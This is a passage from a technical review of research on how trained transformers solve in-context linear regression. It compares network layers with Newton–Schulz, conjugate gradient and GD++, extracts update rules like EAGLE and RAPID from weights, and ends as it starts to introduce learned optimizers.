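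The researchers compared each layer with known algorithms in two ways. First, they compared errors. The network and the algorithm each predicted the next output after one example, after two, and so on, which gave two lists of errors for each prompt. The similarity was the cosine of the angle between the lists, averaged over prompts. Second, they compared induced weights. For one fixed context, they fitted a linear model to the network's predictions on many random queries and computed the cosine between the fitted weights and the algorithm's. For each layer, they then looked for the number of algorithm steps that gave the highest similarity.

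The table gives the best matches by error similarity. For gradient descent, the researchers tested one step and then multiples of 50.

| Layer | Newton–Schulz iterations | Conjugate gradient steps | Gradient descent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | 250 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 400–1,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 37 or more | 900 or more |

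From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton–Schulz iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the network grows much faster, and some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last three layers add little because the network has nearly reached the least-squares solution by then. The same trend appears in the induced weights, in networks with one head per layer, in networks with 24 layers, and on prompts with a little noise in the outputs.

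The comparison with conjugate gradient is more informative than the one with gradient descent, because no other method that computes one gradient per step reaches a lower loss on the context. By layer 7 the network matches at least 12 of its steps, although only five layers have made any progress. A network that gained one gradient per layer should have fallen behind. (Conjugate gradient would finish within 20 steps in exact arithmetic, so the higher counts in the table presumably reflect rounding error.)

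The individual iteration counts are less certain than they look because error similarity barely changes near its maximum. At layer 8, it is 0.986 for 15 Newton–Schulz iterations and 0.988 for 18. Error similarity can also be high when the induced weights are unrelated. In the first two layers, it is 0.92 with one Newton–Schulz iteration, but the cosine similarity between the weights is about zero. Both methods predict values close to zero at that point, so their errors are mostly the true outputs with the sign flipped.

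Fu and colleagues then trained on badly conditioned prompts. The input covariance had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, giving a condition number of κ = 100, and its axes pointed in new random directions for every prompt. This rules out the solution from single-layer theory, a fixed preconditioner learned in training, because no fixed matrix suits all rotations. The network still matched 21 Newton–Schulz iterations, the same number as on well-conditioned data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

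Both algorithms match the last layer about equally well. The error similarity there is 0.988 with 21 Newton–Schulz iterations and 0.986 with 3,000 gradient steps, as expected if both have nearly converged to the same answer. The argument against gradient descent is that 12 layers cannot take thousands of steps one at a time.

### How transforming the data speeds up gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a linear attention layer can take a gradient step, and that trained single layers do. If a layer can change the inputs as well as the outputs, this is consistent with the finding that deep networks are far faster than gradient descent. Counting powers of S, the scaled Gram matrix, shows why.

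Starting from zero, k plain gradient steps give

wₖ = η[I + (I − ηS) + … + (I − ηS)ᵏ⁻¹]b.

The bracket is a polynomial in S of degree k − 1. Each step multiplies by S once, which raises the degree by one. In the Newton–Schulz update, Mₖ(2I − SMₖ), the old estimate appears twice and S once, so degree m becomes 2m + 1. Starting from a multiple of the identity, the degree is 1 after one iteration, then 3, 7 and 15.

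A linear attention layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, each computed from the layer's input. In the plain gradient construction, the inputs xᵢ stay fixed from layer to layer and only the outputs change, so only one of the three factors can grow in degree.

GD++ changes the inputs too. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer replaces every input, including the query, with

x′ = (I − γS)x = x − (γ/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x)xᵢ.

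The sum has the form of linear attention with the inputs as queries, keys and values. The scaled Gram matrix of the new inputs is

S′ = (I − γS)S(I − γS) = S(I − γS)²,

a polynomial of degree three in S. The next layer does the same to S′, so the degree triples each time and reaches 3ˡ after l layers. A network with 12 layers that takes plain gradient steps reaches degree 11. If instead the first 11 layers transform the inputs and the last takes a gradient step, the degree is 3¹¹ − 1, or 177,146.

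A high degree is only useful if the polynomial is a good approximation to S⁻¹. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ can produce a good one. Their proof uses the early layers only to transform the inputs and the last layer to take a single gradient step. A transformation turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². They set γ to 1/(3λmax), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the current matrix. The largest eigenvalue then shrinks to 4/9 of its value, while very small ones hardly change. The new condition number is

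κ′ = (4/9)κ / (1 − 1/(3κ))².

When κ is large, each layer multiplies κ by about 4/9. Once κ is close to 1, each layer takes it from 1 + δ to about 1 + ¾δ², roughly squaring its distance from 1. The table applies the formula to κ = 100. Its last column gives the largest fraction of the error that remains along any axis after one further gradient step with the best step size.

| Transforming layers | Condition number | Error left after one gradient step |
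|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.003 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 1.000009 | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 1 + 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Eleven layers of GD++ are therefore enough to reduce the error to a millionth. Newton–Schulz starting from I/λmax also takes eleven iterations, while gradient descent with step 1/λmax takes 1,375. In general, GD++ needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) layers to reach accuracy ε. The first term covers the layers that bring κ down to a small constant, and the second covers the squaring phase. The number of Newton–Schulz iterations grows in the same way.

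Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear attention networks of different depths on noise-free regression. One set could only make GD++ updates, and another had unrestricted weights.

| Layers | Loss, GD++ only | Loss, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.00010 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
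| 7 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |

In the GD++ networks, the second layer reduces the loss by a factor of 5, the third by 18, the fourth by 190 and the fifth by 870. A method with linear convergence would reduce the loss by about the same factor at each layer. The gains shrink after five layers, possibly because of limited numerical precision. These networks needed no retrained readouts, since each was trained to predict from its own last layer. The unrestricted networks did little better than the GD++ ones, so GD++ seems to capture most of what linear attention can achieve on this task.

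The disagreement between the gradient descent account and the Newton account is therefore partly about names. GD++ takes gradient steps, but on data that earlier layers have transformed using the curvature, which makes it a second-order method. Fu and colleagues count this result as support for their conclusion.

### What the lower bounds count

Fu and colleagues also cite classical lower bounds showing that no first-order method can converge much faster than linearly. These bounds limit the degree of the polynomial, so they limit the number of layers only if each layer adds a fixed amount to the degree.

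After k steps, a method that computes one gradient per step and combines the results can only reach estimates of the form p(S)b, where p has degree at most k − 1. Along an axis with curvature λ, the fraction of the error that remains is q(λ) = 1 − λp(λ), a polynomial of degree at most k that equals 1 at λ = 0. For the method to work on every problem with curvatures between λmin and λmax, q must be small throughout that interval. Chebyshev polynomials are the best choice, and the error they leave matches the standard bound for conjugate gradient. At κ = 100, reducing the error to one millionth of its initial value requires degree 73.

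For GD++, q has degree 3ˡ after l transforming layers. Since 3⁴ = 81 is more than 73, the lower bound would allow a network to reach an error of one millionth with four transforming layers and one gradient step. GD++ is consistent with this bound, but it needs eleven layers because its polynomials are not the best ones of their degree.

The bounds also assume more dimensions than steps. In 20 dimensions, conjugate gradient finishes after 20 steps whatever the condition number, so the 2,000 steps that gradient descent needed are weak evidence about first-order methods as a class.

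*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) studies linear transformers with a restricted form of attention that prevents the polynomial degree from growing quickly. It proves that, on regression problems with condition number at most κ, these transformers can reach accuracy ε with on the order of √κ·log(1/ε) layers by using Chebyshev polynomials. It also proves a lower bound for the same architecture with the same dependence on √κ. The polynomial argument predicts the same rate for a network that gains one degree per layer.

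Some problems hardly need depth. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyzed deep linear attention on three kinds of data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or have an uneven covariance that is the same for every prompt, extra layers help only when examples are limited. With unlimited examples, S equals the known covariance, and one step with a fixed preconditioner solves the problem. If the covariance has new random axes in each prompt, depth helps even with unlimited examples, because the network has to estimate the curvature from the prompt. The κ = 100 experiment used this third kind of data, so it tests iteration better than the original task does.

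The benefit of depth also depends on the distribution of the hidden weights. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives this relationship in the limit of infinitely many noisy examples, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the hidden weights are Gaussian, the best estimate is the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, shrunk by a constant, which takes one step to compute. For other distributions, the best estimate is generally a nonlinear function of that average, so extra layers may help for reasons unrelated to inverting a matrix.

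### Newton's method written into the weights

A transformer can also run Newton–Schulz directly. Fu and colleagues give weights for this in which each position j stores its input xⱼ and a second vector Mxⱼ, where M is the current estimate of the inverse. An attention layer uses the stored vectors Mxⱼ as keys and values and the plain input x as the query. Up to a constant, the resulting sum is

Σⱼ (Mxⱼ)(Mxⱼ·x) = MSMx.

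The layer subtracts half of MSMx from Mx, and the feed-forward network doubles the result to give 2Mx − MSMx, which is the next Newton–Schulz estimate applied to x. Each iteration therefore takes one layer. Three more layers set up the starting estimate and five produce the prediction, so k iterations require k + 8 layers in total.

This construction proves that transformers can express the algorithm, but it doesn't describe the trained network. With 12 layers, the construction can run only four iterations, whereas the trained network matched 21. The construction also stores at least two 20-dimensional vectors, or 40 numbers, at each position. In a separate experiment, a network with one head per layer and only 32 numbers per position still reproduced least squares, so it cannot have used this layout.

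Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduced the overhead in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* Their linear-attention transformer uses two layers per Newton–Schulz iteration for a general matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. It runs k iterations for least squares in k + 3 layers if the prompt is in a special format that includes copies of the identity matrix.

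They also trained linear attention networks with one to six layers on prompts with 50 examples in 10 dimensions. They compared the predictions with those of Newton–Schulz, which squares the error at each step, and a third-order variant, which cubes it. The trained networks fell between the two. A plausible reason is the highest power of a matrix that each method can compute. Starting from a symmetric matrix, two linear attention layers can produce its ninth power, while two Newton–Schulz iterations reach the seventh and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth. Adding layers beyond the fourth brought no clear improvement, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training deep linear attention networks.

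By this count, a linear attention layer can at most triple the polynomial's degree, while three Newton–Schulz iterations multiply it by about eight. This limit does not apply to the softmax layers in Fu and colleagues' experiments, because softmax and feed-forward networks can compute functions that are not low-degree polynomials. Newton–Schulz also uses a much higher degree than necessary. Starting from a multiple of S, it needs 18 iterations to reduce the error to one millionth at κ = 100, which produces a polynomial of degree 524,287. The best polynomial achieves this with a degree of about 73. A network with well-tuned coefficients can therefore reduce the error in one layer as much as three Newton–Schulz iterations would, without carrying out those iterations.

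The gap between construction and training is even wider for logistic regression. Giannou and colleagues show how a transformer can approximate Newton's method on a logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, using at least 11 layers per step. Transformers they trained to output the solution did better in their first few layers than this construction would.

### Why causal masks complicate repeated steps

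The GD++ analysis and most of the Newton constructions let every position attend to every example. Language models, and the network that Fu and colleagues trained, use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask still allows one correct gradient step, but it makes a second step incorrect.

Suppose a one-dimensional prompt contains four examples, each with input 1 and output 1, so the correct weight is 1. Each layer adds a quarter of the summed errors to the prediction. After the first layer, the fourth position has used all four examples and correctly predicts 1. The first three positions have used only one, two and three examples, so they predict 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The errors stored at the four positions are now 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Gradient descent on all four examples would have reached the correct weight after one step, but the second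 layer adds a quarter of the sum of these stored errors, 0.375, to the fourth position's prediction, raising it to 1.375.

A correct second step at the fourth position requires the errors of that position's current model on all four examples. The available errors instead come from earlier positions' models, which were fitted to less data. In their work on next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a biased algorithm that they expect to be slower than gradient descent. GD++ has a similar problem under a causal mask, since each position would transform its input with a different matrix. Causal masking also affects the Newton construction. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to causal attention for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, but they don't bound the resulting errors.

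Von Oswald and colleagues avoid the bias by leaving the data alone and transforming only the query. Their multi-layer proposition covers the same task as their single-layer result, predicting the next vector in a sequence s₁, s₂, …, but adds a penalty on large weights. Let

Gₜ = Σᵣ sᵣsᵣᵀ + μI, with r running from 1 to t − 1,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The best linear model's prediction for the next vector is

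Σᵣ sᵣ₊₁(sᵣ·z), where z = Gₜ⁻¹sₜ.

This is a linear attention layer with z as the query, so once position t holds z, one layer gives the exact answer. The earlier layers only have to solve Gₜz = sₜ. The simplest method expands the inverse as a Neumann series:

z = sₜ + (I − Gₜ)sₜ + (I − Gₜ)²sₜ + …

The series converges if the eigenvalues of Gₜ lie between 0 and 2. Richardson iteration adds a step size α, so that it can handle other scales:

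zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − α(Gₜzₖ − sₜ).

Chebyshev iteration lets the step size vary and adds a multiple of the previous change, zₖ − zₖ₋₁. With good coefficients, this lowers the number of steps from order κ to order √κ. The product Gₜzₖ takes the most computation in each step. Apart from the penalty term, it equals Σᵣ sᵣ(sᵣ·zₖ), which a linear attention layer can compute. Because the keys and values come from the original vectors, which never change, the mask causes no bias.

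According to the proposition, the vector z should gradually form in the network's activations. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with probes, simple linear models trained to read a quantity from one layer's activations. They trained one set of probes to read the next vector in the sequence, as a measure of progress toward the prediction, and another to read z. Both sets became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts, in linear attention networks and in complete softmax transformers. They conclude that the networks reduce the internal objective and improve its conditioning at the same time. The probes for z are more specific evidence of this than the rate of convergence, because many fast algorithms never compute z. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers might not use it.

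They also found that softmax transformers with three and seven attention layers had almost the same loss at every context length as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm's coefficients to perform as well as possible, not to match the transformers.

This seems to contradict the evidence for second-order convergence, because Chebyshev iteration gains only one power of Gₜ per layer. The tasks may explain the difference. Noise in the sequences limits how accurate any prediction can be, and the penalty term keeps the condition number down, so a first-order method with tuned coefficients can come close to the best possible loss in a few steps. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which method would be faster on a harder problem.

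The theory is less complete for this kind of sequence than for ordinary regression. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that logarithmic depth is enough for the loss to fall quickly as the sequence gets longer, and gives a lower bound suggesting that a single linear attention layer cannot learn such systems. It is not known whether some fixed number of layers would be enough, or whether training finds the solutions the theorem describes.

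### From a rate to an algorithm

A convergence rate can rule out algorithms that are too slow, but it is weaker evidence of which remaining algorithm a network uses. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, even the rate is somewhat uncertain because the readouts were retrained. A linear readout cannot do the regression itself, because its weights are the same for every prompt, but it can combine partial results that the network never combines at that depth. If a layer's vector contained the predictions after one, two and three gradient steps, a trained readout could mix them into a better estimate, much as Chebyshev iteration does. This would make convergence look faster without raising the degree of the polynomial, so it could not make the degree grow exponentially with depth if each layer computed only one gradient.

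Results from another architecture also suggest that the readouts don't explain the whole effect. Fu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a ten-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. A readout trained on its first layer predicted as well as the full network. Retraining the readout therefore doesn't produce layer-by-layer improvement in every network, although the LSTM was also much worse at the task.

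BFGS fits the transformer about as well as Newton–Schulz does. This widely used optimization method builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature from the changes between successive gradients. Over layers 6 to 11, the number of BFGS steps that matches each layer grows linearly with depth. Because both methods fit about equally well, Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates *some* second-order method.

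The good fit of BFGS weakens even this claim a little. BFGS computes only gradients, never the curvature directly. On a least-squares problem, if it starts from a multiple of the identity, its estimates stay within the set that conjugate gradient searches, so in exact arithmetic it cannot reach a lower context loss than conjugate gradient in the same number of steps. A network that resembles BFGS may therefore still use only gradients. The progress each layer makes is better evidence of whether the network uses more.

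Even a close match in both rate and predictions can break down on unfamiliar inputs. Giannou and colleagues varied one coordinate of the query while holding most of the query and the examples' hidden weights fixed. Within the range common in training, the linear attention networks behaved like a method between Newton–Schulz and its third-order variant. Outside that range, their predictions no longer followed the underlying linear function. Newton–Schulz predictions are linear in the query at any scale, so the networks had learned a different computation that matches it on familiar inputs.

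## Reading the update rule out of trained weights

Comparing a network's predictions with an algorithm's can never fully establish which algorithm the network runs, but the network's weights determine its output on every input. If a network is small enough, researchers can simplify its weights until they can write the resulting computation as an algorithm, then measure how much the simplification changed the network's output.

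### From weights to an algorithm

An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product. Doubling every query and halving every key changes both matrices but none of the attention scores, so the separate matrices can look random even when the head does something simple. The value and output matrices also matter only through their product. Researchers therefore start by computing the query–key and value–output products for each head.

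In networks trained on linear problems, these products often consist of blocks that are close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Researchers set small entries to zero (pruning) and replace entries of similar size with one shared value (clustering). Substituting the simplified products into the attention formula gives an explicit update rule. They then run this rule on the same inputs as the network and compare either the final predictions or, for a stricter test, the vectors after every layer.

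Von Oswald and colleagues applied this procedure to their linear attention networks for next-vector prediction. They averaged the diagonal of each block and rebuilt the products from identity matrices scaled by these averages, which left 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200. By the end of training, a six-layer network had the same test loss as its compressed version. In a second training run, averaging the trained and compressed weights hardly changed the loss.

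The compressed version described the network briefly and accurately, but they still could not tell which algorithm it implemented. Six layers of linear attention compute a polynomial of degree up to 3⁶ = 729 in the input vectors, and even with so few parameters the formula was too convoluted to match exactly to their proposed optimizer, so they turned to probes.

### EAGLE, a rule for completing matrices

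Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, extracted an interpretable rule. Each prompt is a 20-by-20 matrix with blocks A and C in the top rows and B and D in the bottom rows. The network must fill in D, the 2-by-2 block in the bottom right corner. This is possible because, without noise, the bottom rows are linear combinations of the top rows, so B = WA and D = WC for the same matrix W. Linear regression is the special case in which B has one row and C has one column. The columns of A are then the example inputs, B holds their outputs, C is the query input and D is the answer.

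The matrices had rank 10 and condition numbers of around 1,000, and half of them contained some noise. The network used linear attention only, without feed-forward layers or layer normalization. Pruning it from eight heads per layer to one had little effect on the error. The two weight products were then almost diagonal, and clustering reduced their 800 entries to three numbers per layer. Up to the sign of D, the resulting rule is:

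A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

B ← B − ηρBAᵀA

C ← C − γρAAᵀC

D ← D + γρBAᵀC

Here ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, and η and γ are constants. All four updates use the old values on the right-hand side, and D starts at zero. Lutz and colleagues call the rule EAGLE.

The updates to A and B multiply both matrices on the right by I − ηρAᵀA. This preserves the relationship B = WA and, with a suitable η, brings the singular values of A closer together. The updates to C and D leave the sum D + WC unchanged, because D gains W times what C loses. This sum starts equal to the correct answer, so once C has shrunk to zero, D equals that answer. In regression terms, each layer uses the examples to cancel part of the query and adds the matching outputs to the prediction. Each layer multiplies C by I − γρAAᵀ, so C shrinks quickly in every direction only if AAᵀ is well conditioned, and the update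 to A improves this conditioning.

For regression, this is the GD++ update. Lutz and colleagues object to calling it gradient descent, partly because the network never stores an estimate of W. But their appendix gives an equivalent version that stores an estimate and updates it by a gradient step on the transformed A and B. After every layer, applying that estimate to the original C gives exactly the same D as the original version, so both names describe the same computation.

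### The same rule under three restrictions

Lutz and colleagues trained separate networks in three settings. The table gives the largest mean squared difference per entry between the network and the extracted rule after any of four layers.

| Setting | Restriction | What the trained layers do | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | none | apply the rule to the whole matrix | 0.00053 |
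| Distributed | each head has the data of one machine | apply the rule on each machine, then average C and D | 0.00014 |
| Limited computing | queries and keys have 5 dimensions | apply the rule to a random compression of A and B | 0.00001 |

In the distributed setting, the architecture allowed the heads to share all their data, but after training they shared only the updates to C and D, which are much smaller than A and B. In the limited setting, both weight products contained a rank-5 block that resembled a random projection. The rule assumes that the two blocks are the same, but they differed by 28% after rescaling.

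These differences are small but not negligible compared with the trained network's own squared error on the hidden block, which was about 0.001. When the researchers also fixed the ratio γ/η at 1.92 in every layer, they reported a squared prediction error of 0.00035, presumably measured against the network's own predictions. The simplified rule therefore reproduces the network's answers closely, but probably not all of its mistakes.

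### Trained constants and the convergence theorem

The convergence theorem sets η = 1/3 and γ = 1. The condition number of AAᵀ then falls exactly as it does under GD++, including the final phase of quadratic convergence. The number of layers needed for accuracy ε therefore again grows like log κ + log log(1/ε).

Suppose AAᵀ has a largest eigenvalue of 1 and a smallest of 0.01. The first layer removes all the error along the steep direction, since 1 − γ = 0. Along the flat direction, 82% of the error remains after four layers, 36% after six, 0.7% after eight and 0.002% after nine. The tenth layer reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its initial value. GD++ with its only gradient step in the last layer needs eleven layers to reduce the error below one millionth of its initial value.

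Lutz and colleagues report η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 for the trained networks. These values do not work in the rule as written. With γ = 1.9, the first layer would leave 90% of the error in the steepest direction, with the sign flipped. With η = 1, it would also erase that direction from A, so no later layer could correct the error. The values are probably on a different scale. Elsewhere in the paper, ρ is 1/(3‖A‖²) and the constants are η = 1 and γ = 3, which is equivalent to the theorem's choice. If the trained values use that scale, they correspond to η ≈ 0.33 and γ ≈ 0.63 in the rule as written.

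The ratio γ/η, which doesn't depend on the scale, is 1.9 in the trained networks and 3 in the theorem. The fast final phase requires the theorem's ratio, with η = 1/3 for the squaring and γ = 1 so that one step removes nearly all the error once A is well conditioned. With γ = 0.63, each late layer would still leave 37% of the error. The theorem's guarantee relies on constants that the researchers chose, so it doesn't fully apply to the trained networks. This probably reduces accuracy only slightly in a four-layer network, which hardly reaches the final phase.

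The network also differs from the algorithm in how it scales its steps. EAGLE computes ‖A‖ for every matrix and recomputes it after every layer, whereas the network uses fixed weights that training adjusted to the largest ‖A‖ in a typical batch. The network's training loss occasionally jumped, and Lutz and colleagues think this happened when a matrix had an unusually large norm and the learned solver failed to converge. Multiplying a prompt by a large constant should therefore make the network fail but not EAGLE, even if the two match closely on prompts like those in training.

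As a standalone method, EAGLE needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient at a condition number of 10,000. However, each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices, which for the 240-by-240 matrices in this test takes at least 240 times as much arithmetic as a conjugate gradient step. EAGLE compares better when data is spread over several machines that can exchange only short messages. Conjugate gradient cannot be used in that setting, and plain gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds as EAGLE.

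### Random rotations make a softmax network readable

Linear attention made this extraction easier because the whole network is a polynomial. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to softmax attention. The networks had up to 30 layers, with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Every prompt contained 15 noise-free examples in 15 dimensions, so it had a unique solution, but the Gram matrix was usually badly conditioned.

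The researchers changed the network to make its weights interpretable. A linear system Xw = y still describes the same problem if you rotate the inputs' coordinates or replace the equations with rotated combinations of one another. At every layer, the researchers drew one random rotation of each kind, applied attention to the rotated data, then rotated the result back before adding it to the residual stream. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers introduced this technique for classification, using permutations.

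The rotations were present throughout training, so a layer could not rely on any particular coordinate or example. Its query–key product became close to γ times the identity on the input coordinates, and its value–output product close to α times the identity. These two numbers per layer replace 512 matrix entries. This γ multiplies the scores and is unrelated to the γ in EAGLE.

Let G = XXᵀ be the Gram matrix, with the inner products between examples as its entries, and let U be the random rotation of the equations. Each layer computes

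K = softmax(γUGUᵀ) and T = I + αUᵀKU,

where the softmax acts on each row. It then replaces X with TX and y with Ty. If Xw = y, then TXw = Ty, so every layer produces a new system with the same solution. The Gram matrix becomes TGTᵀ.

This resembles adding multiples of one equation to another when solving a system by hand. For example, the equations w₁ = 1 and 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 2 have the solution (1, 2). The Gram matrix has a condition number of 9 because the two input vectors point in similar directions. Subtracting half of the second equation from the first gives 0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0, which leaves the solution unchanged and lowers the condition number to 3.6.

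The query follows the same pattern. A layer adds a combination of the example inputs to the query and the same combination of their outputs to the output slot. The inner product of the updated query with w then equals the error of the prediction so far. The network gets the right answer by shrinking the query to zero, as EAGLE does with C.

### Testing the two-number rule

Lutz and colleagues replaced every layer of their 30-layer networks with the two-number version and ran both on the same new prompts with the same rotations. The squared correlation between their predictions was above 0.98. The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The median condition number of G fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, and it fell similarly in the two-number version.

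The condition number did not fall steadily and sometimes rose again near the last layers. Training rewards only the final prediction, not better conditioning at every layer. The best indicator of an improvement was that α and γ had opposite signs and |α| was less than 1. With a negative γ and a positive α, for example, the layer mixes into each rotated equation mostly equations whose inputs point away from its own, which weakens the strongest overlaps. About 80% of layers met this condition. In the median layer of this kind, the conditioning improved on 95.5% of prompts.

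The learned method also differs from the standard ones. Lutz and colleagues averaged the errors of separately trained networks within two groups and compared the averages on the same prompts. The two groups' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with the errors of gradient descent or conjugate gradient. A network that imitated either method should have shared more of that method's errors.

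It is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary transformers. Reordering the examples doesn't change how softmax attention treats them, but replacing them with rotated combinations does. Training with rotations therefore rules out some algorithms that an ordinary network could learn, and it supplies the random mixing that the extracted rule depends on. The tests compare the rule with networks trained this way, on prompts from the training distribution, so they don't show that a network trained without rotations would learn the same rule.

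### What the researchers added to make RAPID

Lutz and colleagues turned the extracted rule into RAPID, a standalone preconditioner for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. RAPID has no trained parts, and several of its components differ from what the network learned.

| | Extracted from the network | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | dense random rotations, imposed in training | random sign flips and a Hadamard transform |
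| What each row receives | a softmax average of all rows | a fraction of one other row |
| Step size α | learned, mostly close to 1 | set by a formula, at most 0.12 in the main synthetic tests |
| Length | 30 layers | up to 500 steps |

The Hadamard transform is a fixed rotation that a computer can apply quickly with additions, subtractions and one final rescaling. After the mixing, RAPID finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row and adds a small multiple of the corresponding row. It makes the same change to the columns, which keeps the matrix symmetric.

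A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose all eigenvalues are 1 except one, λ. Adding a small fraction α of row j to row i, then doing the same with the columns, changes λ by about 2αλaᵢⱼ/(λ − 1), where aᵢⱼ is the matrix entry that links the two rows. If aᵢⱼ is negative, λ moves toward 1 whether it started above or below. For other matrices, a single correction can worsen the conditioning.

On artificial 1,024-dimensional matrices with condition numbers near 10,000, 500 steps of RAPID reduced the average condition number to between 4.8 and 6.1, depending on how the eigenvalues were spread. The researchers also tested 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection, chosen by size and condition number. RAPID improved all of them at each of the six step counts tested. After 500 steps, their average condition number fell from about 95,000 to 4,600, and conjugate gradient needed 41 iterations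 instead of 266.

That saves 225 iterations but requires 500 preconditioning steps, each of which takes more work than an iteration. Preconditioning therefore reduces the total work only if several systems share the same matrix. In shorter runs, the work saved is closer to the work added, since 100 steps saved 121 iterations. Lutz and colleagues leave a proper comparison of running times to future work.

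They also prove that a variant of RAPID reaches any fixed target condition number above 1 in an expected number of steps roughly proportional to d log κ, apart from logarithmic factors in the dimension d. The variant uses uniformly random rotations and lets each row choose only within a small block of rows, which prevents too many rows from choosing the same one. In experiments, the type of rotation made almost no difference, but the blocks slowed the method a lot. After 100 steps, the condition number had fallen by 1% to 16% with blocks and by 43% to 72% without. No proof covers the faster, practical version.

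### Solving by division instead of iteration

Linear attention can only add and multiply, so a network built from it alone must use a polynomial to approximate division, as iterative methods do. Layer normalization, which most language models use, removes this restriction because it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

Hagiwara studied whether small networks use it to solve regression problems directly. Each prompt has 50 noisy points (xᵢ, yᵢ) near a line, and the network must predict y at a new input u. Least squares gives

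ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means, V is the variance of the inputs and C is now the covariance between inputs and outputs. Two layers of linear attention with layer normalization are enough to compute this almost exactly. The first layer subtracts the means. The second forms a vector such as (V, s, −s, −V), in which s is a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄). The mean of this vector is zero and its standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so normalization turns s into √2·s/V. The output weights then restore the scale.

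*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) was the first attempt to find this mechanism in trained networks, and it was only partly successful. In two of ten training runs, the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside the second layer's normalization had a correlation above 0.9 with 1/V. The most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used a different method. Even in the run that Hagiwara analyzed in detail, the mechanism accounted for only part of the output.

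The follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), added a mask that keeps the query out of the averages. The correlation with 1/V was again above 0.9 in two of ten runs, this time including the most accurate one. In that run, the output weights spread the solution over many positions, with extra terms that canceled in the sum. The total matched the least-squares formula almost perfectly. The correlation with 1/V is better evidence for division than this match, which reveals little about the mechanism because Hagiwara trained the network to output the least-squares prediction.

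Accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses this solver or an iterative one. The analyzed network had an error of 0.000058, and four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size had an error of 0.000061. Both do well because with 50 standard normal inputs V varies by only about 20% around 1, and a short polynomial approximates 1/V well over that range. Two layers seem too few for four plain gradient steps, which suggests that this network uses division, but Hagiwara expects that larger networks might use gradient descent instead. Most of the other runs showed no clear sign of this mechanism, even though they had the same architecture and the same kind of data, so a rule extracted from one trained network may not describe another.

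## What research on learned optimizers contributes

A learned optimizer is a neural network that researchers train to update the parameters of other models. It replaces hand-designed methods such as gradient descent or Adam, which adapts each parameter's step size using running averages of its gradients. Researchers know from the start that it is an optimizer, whereas they must first find out whether a transformer's forward pass contains one. They choose the loss and can record every step, so learned optimizers are good test subjects for methods of analyzing trained optimizers. Ten years of attempts to make them practical have also shown how a trained optimization rule can fail in new conditions.

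### Design and training

Most current designs apply one small network separately to every parameter of the target model. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list the 39 inputs of a common version. They include the parameter's value, its current gradient g, and three running averages of past gradients, each updated as

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,

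with β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. A larger β gives a longer memory. Other inputs are averages of the squared gradient, some of them taken over whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, and 11 numbers that encode the step count. The running averages and the step count make up the optimizer's state, which is what it carries from one step to the next. The network outputs a direction and a magnitude, which together determine how much the parameter changes.

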